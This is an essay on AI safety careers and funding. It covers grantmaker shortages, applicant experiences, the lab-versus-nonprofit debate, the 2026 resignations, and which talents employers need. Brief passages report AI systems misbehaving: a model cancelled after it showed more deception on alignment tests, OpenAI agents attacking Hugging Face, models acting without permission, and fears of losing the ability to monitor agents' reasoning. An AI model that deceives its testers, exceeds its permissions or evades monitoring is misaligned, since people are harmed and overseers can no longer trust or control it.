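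A funder can also investigate each grant less thoroughly. A commenter named Buhl suggested that Coefficient might be short of grantmakers because it expects them to form their own detailed views on each grant. Hazell replied in June that AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. Coefficient's faster approvals in 2026 support his claim and suggest that some of the shortage came from its own procedures.

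### How many grantmakers the field needs

Marcus Abramovitch got his figure of 28 workers per grantmaker by projecting from the 2022 and 2025 counts of the AI safety workforce. He thought the true load was lighter, because many of those workers are at frontier labs, other companies or governments and don't need grants. If 400 of the 1,400 workers don't need grants, there are 20 to support for each of the 50 grantmakers. Abramovitch also expected that renewing grants to established organisations would take little more than a look at their plans.

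The Coefficient grantmaker who replied to him preferred to count everyone who could work in the field if funded, which changes the result a great deal. If one worker costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $1 billion pays for 4,000 people, or 80 per grantmaker. Many would not yet work in AI safety, so someone would have to recruit them and find or create organisations to employ them.

The same grantmaker added that staff handling renewals can also advise grantees on strategy, help them make important hires and encourage them to expand. One colleague worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent problems in information security, and Heron then set up programmes to address them.

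Abramovitch was not convinced. He wrote that many people think almost anyone could work on AI safety with enough funding, so a ratio based on potential workers would always seem to justify more grantmakers. There must be a limit, because if the field had one grantmaker for every worker, some grantmakers would clearly be more useful running projects.

He is right about the limit, but nobody knows where it is. When a commenter asked Hazell whether 20 workers per grantmaker was too many or too few, he replied that it depended on the field's maturity, the money available and the supply of good ideas. The number of workers also depends partly on how many grantmakers there are to fund them. Neither ratio can show how much one more grantmaker would add.

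### Whether the field lacks strong projects

Aaron Scher, commenting in July, asked what would show that a funder needed more grantmakers, since almost every organisation thinks it is short of staff. He said it depended on the supply of money and strong applicants. If money is scarce and strong applicants are plentiful, a few good grantmakers can choose among them. If both are plentiful, funders need more staff to handle applications and screen out harmful projects. But Scher thought AI safety had plenty of money and too few strong applicants, which would leave another grantmaker with little to evaluate. The argument for hiring one would then depend on active grantmaking.

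In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, an appeal for recruiters to join the search, Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had used active grantmaking several times with what he thought was great success, though he gave no success rate. In his May post he acknowledged that founders were scarce too, but argued that grantmakers could find more of them by searching longer. Much of the team's success had come from people outside its immediate networks.

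Buhl, who had done some work on launching new projects, was more sceptical. Buhl argued that a vision is hard to convey to someone else, and that people talented enough to carry it out are usually busy with something equally good. As a rule of thumb, Buhl thought that founding one project yourself usually achieves more than getting other people to found a couple. Scher suggested spending more on ordinary field-building instead.

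Coefficient Giving's experience in 2026 supports both sides. In September it wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, which fits Scher's diagnosis. Hiring a potential founder as a grantmaker could make that shortage worse. But Coefficient also invited proposals from organisations that help people into high-impact careers, expecting to spend about $5 million. It received 474 applications and awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations, partly because so many of the proposals were good. The call was not limited to AI safety, and a careers programme may be easier to start than a research organisation. Still, the result suggests that a funder can underestimate how many good projects an open call will attract.

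Coefficient could settle much of this argument by publishing how many founder searches it has begun, how many produced an organisation and how those organisations are doing. It could keep sensitive projects anonymous.

### What applicants experience

It makes sense for an employer to encourage doubtful candidates to apply, because each extra application takes only a few minutes to read and may come from an excellent person who would otherwise have stayed away. Applicants put in most of the time. If each of the 1,500 people in Coefficient's round spent two hours on the forms, they spent 3,000 hours in total, more than a year and a half of full-time work. Coefficient Giving pays candidates for its work tests, which can take five hours, but applicants across the field are generally not paid for the forms and essays that come first.

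A commenter called AnonSoothsayer wrote that it is humiliating when employers say AI safety needs more people, urge anyone in doubt to apply, and then tell those they reject that too many people applied. AnonSoothsayer wanted employers to state the experience they really expect, even if that was 1,000 hours of previous work in the field. The complaint about vague requirements is fair, although the commenter is angry and assumes bad motives.

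Even well-connected people misunderstood what Coefficient wanted. When Alexander asked in April why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them, Hazell replied that the bottleneck was people with perhaps six years' experience. Alexander took this as a requirement and wrote in May that job adverts should state it. Muehlhauser and Hazell then explained that grantmakers did not need to be senior. By then, Alexander had stopped urging friends who seemed suitable to apply for such jobs, because he had seen so many people put in the effort and get rejected.

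People without a technical speciality have particular trouble working out where they fit. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes Marais's attempt to enter the field after working as a freelance web designer and developer. Marais was worried about how AI was changing web design, and decided to switch careers after seeing a video about a scenario for rapid AI progress.

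A long career in another field doesn't necessarily help a candidate. One senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another reached the final interview and found that the interviewer didn't know the work they had submitted earlier. Several people told a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although the specialist's job had often required quick decisions with very little information. Many candidates get no useful feedback, so they can't tell whether they lack a skill, explained their experience badly or faced stronger competition.

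Hiring managers face difficulties too. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Some candidates' CVs match the advert perfectly, but they can't discuss the experience they list, and some people with impressive records do poorly in work trials. Yet one manager regularly saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified to go further. Many of these accounts come from people who volunteered to talk about a difficult career change, so they probably overstate how often things go wrong.

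Some experienced applicants have given up after months of trying, and others have started their own projects instead. Applicants with savings or a partner's income can keep trying longer, so employers may be choosing from the people who could afford to wait.

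## Why researchers choose or refuse a frontier lab

Experienced safety researchers can often choose between a frontier lab and a nonprofit, university or government institute. Many of these researchers think the labs may be building something that could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to work inside a lab or to stay out. Several researchers publicly left labs in the autumn of 2026, and the disagreement reached a much wider audience.

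### What a lab offers

In his October 2026 open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. But he concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. They can study a model before its release, see how the company trained it, and run experiments that a nonprofit could not afford.

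Some safety work exists only at labs. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its report distinguishes research on new safety methods from building those methods into products. If researchers find a way to make a chatbot refuse more dangerous requests, engineers then have to fit the method into the company's software and check that the chatbot still follows ordinary instructions, writes good code and gets its facts right. Outsiders can't study these trade-offs properly because they don't have the production systems.

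This argument applies to fewer people than it might seem. According to MATS Research, labs mostly give the production jobs to senior engineers they already employ. Former fellows are more likely to join a research team, and a nonprofit may be able to offer similar work.

Lab staff can also influence whether a model is released. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. An outside group without access to the model could not have run those tests before the planned launch.

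Another argument is that nobody can learn to make a dangerous technology safe without building it. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* (2026) compares AI to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't fully test without going to space. The comparison supports doing safety research on the most advanced models. It doesn't show that companies need to build those models as fast as they can, or that the people testing them should work for the companies.

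Labs also have many experienced researchers to learn from. Joe Benton worked at Anthropic under Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, who has studied alignment for almost a decade. Benton later managed the company's Scalable Oversight team, according to Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'* (2026). Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for them to check. Benton moved to METR in 2026, so a few years at a lab can also prepare someone for a job outside the labs.

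### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team studying how advanced AI might transform or endanger the world. In late 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document describing how its model Claude should think and behave. Carlsmith (2025) explains the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* and gives many of the arguments against it.

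Carlsmith thought his background in philosophy suited the job, and that the document would matter more as AI systems gained influence. He had written about alignment from a distance for years, and at Anthropic he could find out what his ideas would look like in practice and work with people who might carry them out. He wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but thought it plausible enough to try.

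Carlsmith's first doubt about the job itself was that instructions help only if the model follows them, and most of the danger may come from AIs that don't. Writing "Do not take over the world" is easy compared with building a system that complies. He gave this objection some weight but still thought the work worth trying.

Carlsmith was also unsure whether Anthropic does more good than harm. A leading AI company speeds up the race, but it can also set good industry norms, publish credible evidence of danger and support regulation. He thought the benefits were probably greater, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He added that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If half of its safety researchers would have worked at METR or a government institute, Anthropic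 can't take full credit for what they do.

Carlsmith did not think that whether Anthropic was good or harmful overall settled whether to work there. People who join an organisation usually strengthen whatever it already does, so joining a harmful one usually does harm. But a particular person's work can have the opposite effect, and he believed this was true of safety researchers he knew at institutions he trusted much less than Anthropic.

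Carlsmith was most willing to accept the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. This concentration could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company and expose the field to a single point of failure. He acknowledged that his move would make this slightly worse, but he went because he thought Anthropic was the best place for him to do this kind of work.

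Before joining, he negotiated how freely he could write. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his own work there. He can write what he likes on other subjects, including AI risk, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he planned to keep the communications staff informed. He expected social pressure and lack of time to restrict him too, and said that no longer being able to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

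Carlsmith took the job despite believing that the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might play an important role in that. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. He supports a coordinated halt. He also thought Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would.

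Carlsmith wrote all this before he started the job, so it shows why a thoughtful person might join a lab but not what they achieve there. His argument also relies on the job being unusual, so a researcher whose experiments would be just as useful at a nonprofit can't make the same case.

### Reasons to stay outside

People who work outside frontier labs don't depend on a lab's commercial success. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He writes that many of his former colleagues, whom he doesn't consider careless, are terrified but keep going because they fear that less conscientious people would take over if their company stopped.

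Benton thinks governments won't slow AI development while only the companies can see how fast it is going. A company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He joined METR to help show that independent checks are possible. An employee can warn managers about a danger, but the public has little reason to trust a company's assessment of itself, even if the people who write it are honest.

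Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 for a similar reason. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* (2025) that it would put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. It has no shareholders, and in October 2026 Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it. Most nonprofits have no such support and depend heavily on a few donors, above all Good Ventures. They are free from commercial pressure but may be reluctant to criticise their donors.

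Outsiders have not always used their freedom to criticise the labs. *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the AI safety community, describes people who accepted arguments for working with the companies and almost never objected when others misused those arguments. By its account, the community did little to challenge the companies until recently.

Some critics argue that safety researchers improve a lab's reputation more than its conduct. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an older forum post, says that advertisements for safety jobs make companies look more careful than they have been. The activist Mikhail Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, accuses Anthropic of attracting idealistic staff with talk of safety, much as OpenAI once did with its nonprofit structure. Carlsmith agreed that taking a job sends some signal of approval, and published his doubts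 partly to limit that signal. The objection is weaker for the minority of staff who criticise their employer openly.

In July 2026 Geoffrey Irving and Ryan Kidd argued that a unique senior post at a nonprofit or government body can matter more than a place among many equally senior people at a lab. Irving leads Resolution, and was previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He therefore knows most sides of the choice, though he now has a new organisation to staff. Kidd helps run MATS.

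Suppose a lab employs 20 equally senior safety researchers, and one more would add four useful studies a year. A government institute has eight junior researchers and nobody to lead them. They finish six useful studies a year, but would finish 14 with a good leader. If nobody else would take either job, a researcher who can lead the team well would add eight studies a year at the institute, twice as many as at the lab.

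The lab may still be the better choice. If a study done inside the lab is three times as likely to change how a company trains or releases its models, the four extra studies at the lab do more good than the eight at the institute. Irving and Kidd's argument is therefore strongest where the post would otherwise go unfilled and the institute's findings have a good chance of being used.

### How the four kinds of employer compare

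Nonprofits usually need a company's consent to study an unreleased model or an internal incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR could investigate because OpenAI brought it in, and it then published a detailed report. A nonprofit can publicise its findings and advise governments, but it can't order a company to do anything.

Universities give researchers the most freedom to choose a question and publish the answer. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI says it aims to turn AI research towards provably beneficial systems, which is a longer-term goal than testing a model due for release next month. Professors also supervise doctoral students for years, while a fellowship often lasts three months. But most academics work with public models and have far less computing power than a lab.

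The UK AI Security Institute describes its task as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. When the British government created the institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. Other officials do have power over the companies. In 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own models after officials found it had similar capabilities (Fortune, 2026). A government researcher may influence such decisions without having the authority to make them.

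The table gives the usual position, though individual jobs vary a great deal.

| | Frontier lab | Research nonprofit | University | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Unreleased models and internal records, depending on the team | Public models, and others if a company agrees | Mostly public models | Public models, and often unreleased ones by agreement |
| Computing power | The most, but safety teams compete with other teams for it | Depends on grants | Usually limited | Depends on public budgets |
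| Freedom to publish | The company can withhold confidential work | Broad, apart from material that companies share in confidence | The broadest | Officials may withhold sensitive findings |
| Authority | Staff advise, and executives decide | Advice and public pressure | Advice and public pressure | Mostly advisory, with access to officials who have legal powers |
| Mentorship | Many senior colleagues | Few senior people for many juniors | Long supervision by a professor | Depends on whether senior posts are filled |
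| Job security | The company can dismiss staff quickly | Depends on renewing grants | Strong with tenure, weak on short contracts | Depends on contracts and political support |

Mentorship is scarce almost everywhere. In the MATS interviews, organisations said they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had money to hire more. Some large organisations had room to supervise more people but could not get permission to add staff. A junior researcher who gets into a lab may therefore learn a lot there, while a senior one may be able to train more people elsewhere.

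### The departures of 2026 and Bengio's appeal

Researchers had left labs in protest before the autumn. In February Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned and wrote that it was difficult to make sure values really guided actions. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was exploring advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* (2026). Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after the company permitted what Down To Earth calls "killer drones". They objected to different things, so the number of departures doesn't measure how many researchers think labs are too reckless to work for.

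Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He left two months before his equity vested, and told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere (Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*).

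Senior colleagues at Anthropic agreed with much of this. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low. He worried about what would happen once AI systems began to build better ones. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

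In early October, David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of its safety reports for 12 frontier models and helped draft its rules for judging whether a model is too risky to release. Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards. According to Voice of Sikkim, he thought AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection, and that the incentive would have to come from outside.

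Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* (2026) also gives OpenAI's reply. The company said that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, that it paused training or held models back when necessary, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim that OpenAI sometimes holds models back, but the Hugging Face attack supports Robinson's complaint that the company finds some problems too late.

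A few days later, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed made their case public. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said managers told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Jasmine Wang warned that the dismissals would frighten other staff, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

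OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, including a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. OpenAI did not say what the breach was in its full statement, which is printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, other staff may now be more cautious about talking to outside evaluators.

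Bengio published his letter on 8 October, the day the three researchers made their complaint. He wrote that he had once ignored warnings about his own research because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he asked lab staff to consider whether they were doing the same. He did not condemn those who stay, but he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to release.

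Bengio also told readers that LawZero and similar organisations lacked people like them. Like METR and Coefficient Giving, he was recruiting, and his description of the labs helped his case. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and someone who thinks outside work is more useful would naturally build an outside organisation. The letter is weaker on what would happen inside the labs if many readers took his advice.

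### Whether resignations make labs less careful

Coxon and Benton had different jobs. Losing a pretraining researcher may slightly slow a company's work on its next model, while losing a safety researcher may mean the company builds the model just as fast but checks it less well. An appeal that draws away only the people who worry most about safety could leave the labs with staff who worry less about it.

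Scott Alexander develops this objection in a post against what he calls SURA, or "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarises and disputes the post in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander supports a global pause in AI development but doesn't expect one. He thinks that without a pause, humanity's best hope is that the companies take alignment seriously and have good people working on it. He argues that telling all such people to quit would, at best, make a pause more likely while giving up some of the protection needed if there isn't one.

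Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for both outcomes. But he thinks public resignations obviously help raise the alarm, and that in moderation they may improve safety even if no pause follows. He also rejects the argument that someone else would do the harmful work anyway, because people could use it to excuse almost anything.

Some invented numbers show why they can disagree so sharply. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95% with a pause and 75% without one. A wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 12%, which by itself improves the overall odds by:

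2% × (95% − 75%) = 0.4 percentage points

The resignations do more harm than good if they also reduce the odds without a pause by more than about half a percentage point. Someone who expects the labs to fail anyway has less to lose by leaving. If they put the odds without a pause at only 20%, they would calculate a benefit of 1.5 points, and the resignations would do net harm only if they reduced those odds by more than about 1.7 points.

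Alexander is fairly optimistic: he puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a really good effort by the companies would succeed at least 90% of the time, even without a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it extremely unrealistic to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months over its rivals. No experiment can settle which of them is right. Much of the argument about resignations therefore depends on a technical judgment on which experts differ enormously.

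The evidence from OpenAI's history is hard to interpret. Eight people known for their concern about safety left within a few months in 2024, including both leaders of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems. OpenAI then closed the team and distributed its work among other groups. But one of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had already been struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (2024). The departures may have weakened safety work at OpenAI, but they were also a response to the low priority the company gave that work.

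### Whether safety staff change what labs do

Leike's complaint suggests that safety researchers who join a lab for its computing power may still get too little, even if the company has more than any university. Alexander is more hopeful. He writes in a forum comment that the companies already have alignment teams and already decide how much to spend on them, so a good argument could lead to a bigger budget. That seems plausible for modest requests, but the Superalignment team had a public promise from the company and still ran short of computing power.

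The clearest sign of staff influence is a July 2026 letter in which frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) counted 1,224 signatures from these employees, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The two companies later paused some training while they investigated what their models had done without permission. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to growing concern among staff. Yet OpenAI told reporters that it had begun to train a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

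Endorsing a request to the government does a company little harm. Safety researchers have much less evidence that they could get a company to give up its lead over rivals, which could harm it a great deal. Carlsmith was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic accepting crippling commercial losses. In an interview that a commenter quotes under Carlsmith's post, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky also declined to name a capability level at which he would stop development. If the danger were uncertain, he said, he would want to know whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act or merely invite ridicule.

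Staff have more power when the company would struggle to replace them. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (2026), argues that labs respond to criticism partly because they fear their employees will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. The shortage of researchers therefore gives those inside the labs more influence as well as higher pay. Quitting in public can make the threat to leave more credible, but someone who has left can't use it again.

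The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a success for internal testing, but OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons not to sell a model that deceives its users. Better evidence would come from cases in which safety staff objected to a profitable model that was ready for release and executives delayed it. Labs rarely publish enough about their internal disagreements for outsiders to count such cases.

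### Whether outside work reaches the labs

An outside researcher's method can affect the models people use only if someone at the company that builds them learns about it, tests it on the company's own systems and persuades the product team that it does not make the model worse at other tasks. The production work that MATS Research describes therefore limits how much outsiders can achieve alone. Companies are most likely to use outside findings that take little effort to try.

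LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system designed to make honest predictions. He believes it could also become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. According to 80,000 Hours, critics also say that frontier systems are improving so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. LawZero could still influence the labs by proving that the design works, but only if they were willing to change how they build their models.

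Public criticism can influence a company more quickly. Wiblin describes a draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated privately. It would have stopped US states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. After an outcry online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Wiblin thought the change did not go far enough, because states would still be unable to halt the training of a dangerous model. He urged Anthropic's staff to keep objecting.

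METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed the public how serious the incident was. OpenAI has since promised to embed outside assessors and said it was completing contracts with them. Korbak feared that OpenAI would instead use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

The investigation also needed people both inside and outside OpenAI. METR had the independence to publish, and Korbak, its main technical contact at OpenAI, could help it understand what had happened. If every safety-minded employee followed Bengio's advice, METR could still ask OpenAI for access, but fewer people there would have a reason to help.

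## What makes a candidate hard to replace

Whether it matters that a researcher leaves a lab or turns down a foundation depends on who would do the job instead. In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes told people that if they didn't take a job, someone else would do it almost as well. It apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for making this sound too simple. Some readers had decided that they would achieve little at a good nonprofit, and others that they could do no real harm in a bad job. 80,000 Hours feared that it had even put people off joining its own staff.

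The correction gave several reasons why a new hire may matter more than the simple argument suggests. The employer might find nobody else, or only someone much worse. If there is a good runner-up, that person can do something useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours suggested that candidates ask what the employer would do if it couldn't hire them.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

The most detailed evidence on the kinds of researcher employers want comes from two sets of interviews by MATS. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff spoke to 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts for half an hour to two hours each. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) uses the interviews to describe three types of researcher.

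An iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to decide what to try next. A connector links theory with experiments and starts new lines of research. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has been cited as a connector. An amplifier understands the research but is best at managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. Experienced researchers often combine these strengths.

| Employer or funder in 2024 | Wanted most | Wanted next |
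|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs had a long list of experiments and needed people to run them. Small organisations had usually formed around one connector's idea and needed people to test it. By the time they had about 20 staff, they also needed managers. Hardly any employers were looking for another connector, although most would have made an exception for an experienced one with a record of good ideas.

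Connectors may still be hard to replace. A commenter pointed out that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A connector who starts a new organisation creates jobs for iterators, but nobody advertises for a founder.

The number of vacancies is also a poor guide to the value of filling one. According to yams and colleagues, many interviewees wanted about 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. But each manager allows an organisation to hire five to ten more iterators. If it couldn't have hired them otherwise, the manager deserves credit for roughly half the team's output, which is the output of 2.5 to 5 employees. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, said that managers were the team's most important vacancy.

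For the late 2025 study, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 people at labs, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and summarised impressions instead of counting answers. Relatively few interviews concerned governance. MATS trains researchers and was asking for donations, so it had an interest in showing that employers need the people it trains.

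Employers still strongly preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. MATS added in a comment that labs were already looking for iterators with excellent "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Employers' forecasts deserve some caution, because those from 2024 had pointed in different directions and MATS had not checked how accurate they were.

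### Why employers want people who need no supervision

A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. An organisation with money for five more researchers but nobody to guide them therefore looks for people who can choose their own projects and work alone. MATS Research found that this made employers extremely selective. Hiring the wrong person wastes a salary and a senior colleague's time.

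Employers find independence hard to judge from an application. They most trust people they have worked with, or references from colleagues whose standards they know. They give academic references much less weight because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A safety researcher who has supervised many fellows can say how a candidate compares with the others.

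Even a three-month fellowship may not show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Some employers wanted to watch candidates for longer. Others preferred four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

Employers with little time reasonably rely on familiar references, but this makes some people look harder to replace than they are. A researcher from another field may be just as good as the first choice but know nobody whose opinion the employer trusts, so the employer wrongly concludes that there is no runner-up.

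Research managers are particularly scarce. They need some knowledge of safety research, management experience and a talent for dealing with people. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, notes that most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it. It suggests that project managers and executive coaches could do the job well. It also says that someone who has managed a growing team of more than 30 people could be very useful to a leading safety organisation, even with little AI experience.

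The rewards may also discourage people from leading. In most companies, the person in charge gets more money and status than the specialists. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that leading a safety organisation often brings more risk and responsibility than research, without any extra reward. If an organisation can't find a leader, a researcher may take over out of a sense of duty. Outsiders then see no vacancy, although the organisation has lost a researcher and may have gained a poor manager.

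Outsiders could probably fill some of these posts. yams and colleagues found that good amplifiers were common in the wider job market and that safety organisations had often successfully hired people with little background in the field for this role. Connectors were almost impossible to find in the wider market, because people learn to reason about AI safety mostly by doing it for a long time. An employer that can't find a research manager therefore has more reason to look outside the field than one that needs someone to invent a new research programme.

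### How many applicants have every trait

Grantmakers need an unusual mixture of strengths. Coefficient Giving looks for people who know the field, judge people and organisations well, and take charge of ill-defined projects. It also wants them to write clearly and show how confident they are in their conclusions. Some of its teams also look for people who are happy to work on many subjects without becoming an expert in one.

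Many people have one or two of these traits. A researcher may know the field well but be a poor judge of whether a founder can run an organisation, while a charity manager may have the opposite problem. Mendel (2025) writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that even strong researchers who look very good on paper sometimes turn out to be unsuitable.

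Suppose a funder wants all five traits, and a quarter of its 1,500 applicants have each one. If the traits are independent, having one makes a person no more or less likely to have another. The expected number of applicants with all five is:

1,500 × (1/4)⁵ = 1,500 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 1.5

So the funder can expect only one or two such people, and has a 23% chance of getting none. Yet about 375 applicants know the field, about 375 write clearly, and about as many have each of the other qualities.

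Some of the traits probably go together. People who have worked in AI safety for years have usually learned about the field and practised writing about it. Suppose half the applicants have none of the traits, while each of the other 750 has a 50% chance of having each one. A quarter of all applicants still have any given trait, but about 23 now have all five.

Other traits may conflict, since people who know a subject deeply may not want to work on many at once. If only 10% of those with deep knowledge also have breadth, and the other traits remain independent, the expected number of candidates with all five falls to 0.6.

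The table also shows what happens if the funder accepts anyone with at least four of the traits.

| How the traits go together | Applicants with all five | Applicants with at least four |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.5 | 23 |
| Half the applicants have none, and the rest have a 50% chance of each | 23 | 141 |
| Knowledge and breadth conflict | 0.6 | 16 |
| The same people have every trait | 375 | 375 |

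A funder could therefore receive 1,500 applications and still struggle to fill ten posts, but only if it is strict and the traits rarely occur together. If the traits are independent, dropping one requirement raises the number of acceptable applicants from one or two to 23. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that it doesn't expect them to meet every criterion, so the right-hand column may describe its situation better. Traits also vary by degree, and a funder might accept a slightly weaker writer who is an excellent judge of people.

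The funder also has to recognise the right people. If 1.5 applicants are suitable and the selection process wrongly passes 1% of the others, about 15 unsuitable people will get through, so most of the finalists will be wrong for the job. This helps explain why employers value a trusted reference so much, and why they may reject someone suitable when they are unsure.

### Committed beginners and experienced outsiders

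Funders often have to choose between a committed beginner and an experienced person from another field. An AI governance grantmaker who spoke anonymously to Zurek usually preferred the beginner. The grantmaker argued that commitment and initiative don't depend on experience, and that a young person can learn the rest. Experienced outsiders don't always work out, and a senior person from inside the field would have to give up other important work.

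Critics say that many governance grantmakers decide which advocacy groups get money but have little experience persuading officials and the public. 80,000 Hours has advised would-be grantmakers to first become very good at something else in their field.

The grantmaker replied that people learn less from doing advocacy than one might expect. A law may take years to pass, and even then nobody knows which meeting or report was decisive, or whether the law will prevent a catastrophe. Experienced advocates often disagree strongly about what works. As Zurek points out, the grantmaker had also started young, and so was partly defending their own career.

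This reply also weakens the case for beginners. If advocates learn little about what works from years of practice, a beginner is unlikely to learn it by reading their proposals. Practice also teaches other things, such as which official can make a decision and when it is too late to change a bill. MATS Research found that direct government experience was one of the main things governance candidates lacked. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how they made policy. A grantmaker with the same gap could easily fund a well-written plan that had no chance of reaching the right people.

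Beginners can still do well with good supervision, and Muehlhauser's team has hired several who did. But Muehlhauser writes that Coefficient can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers.

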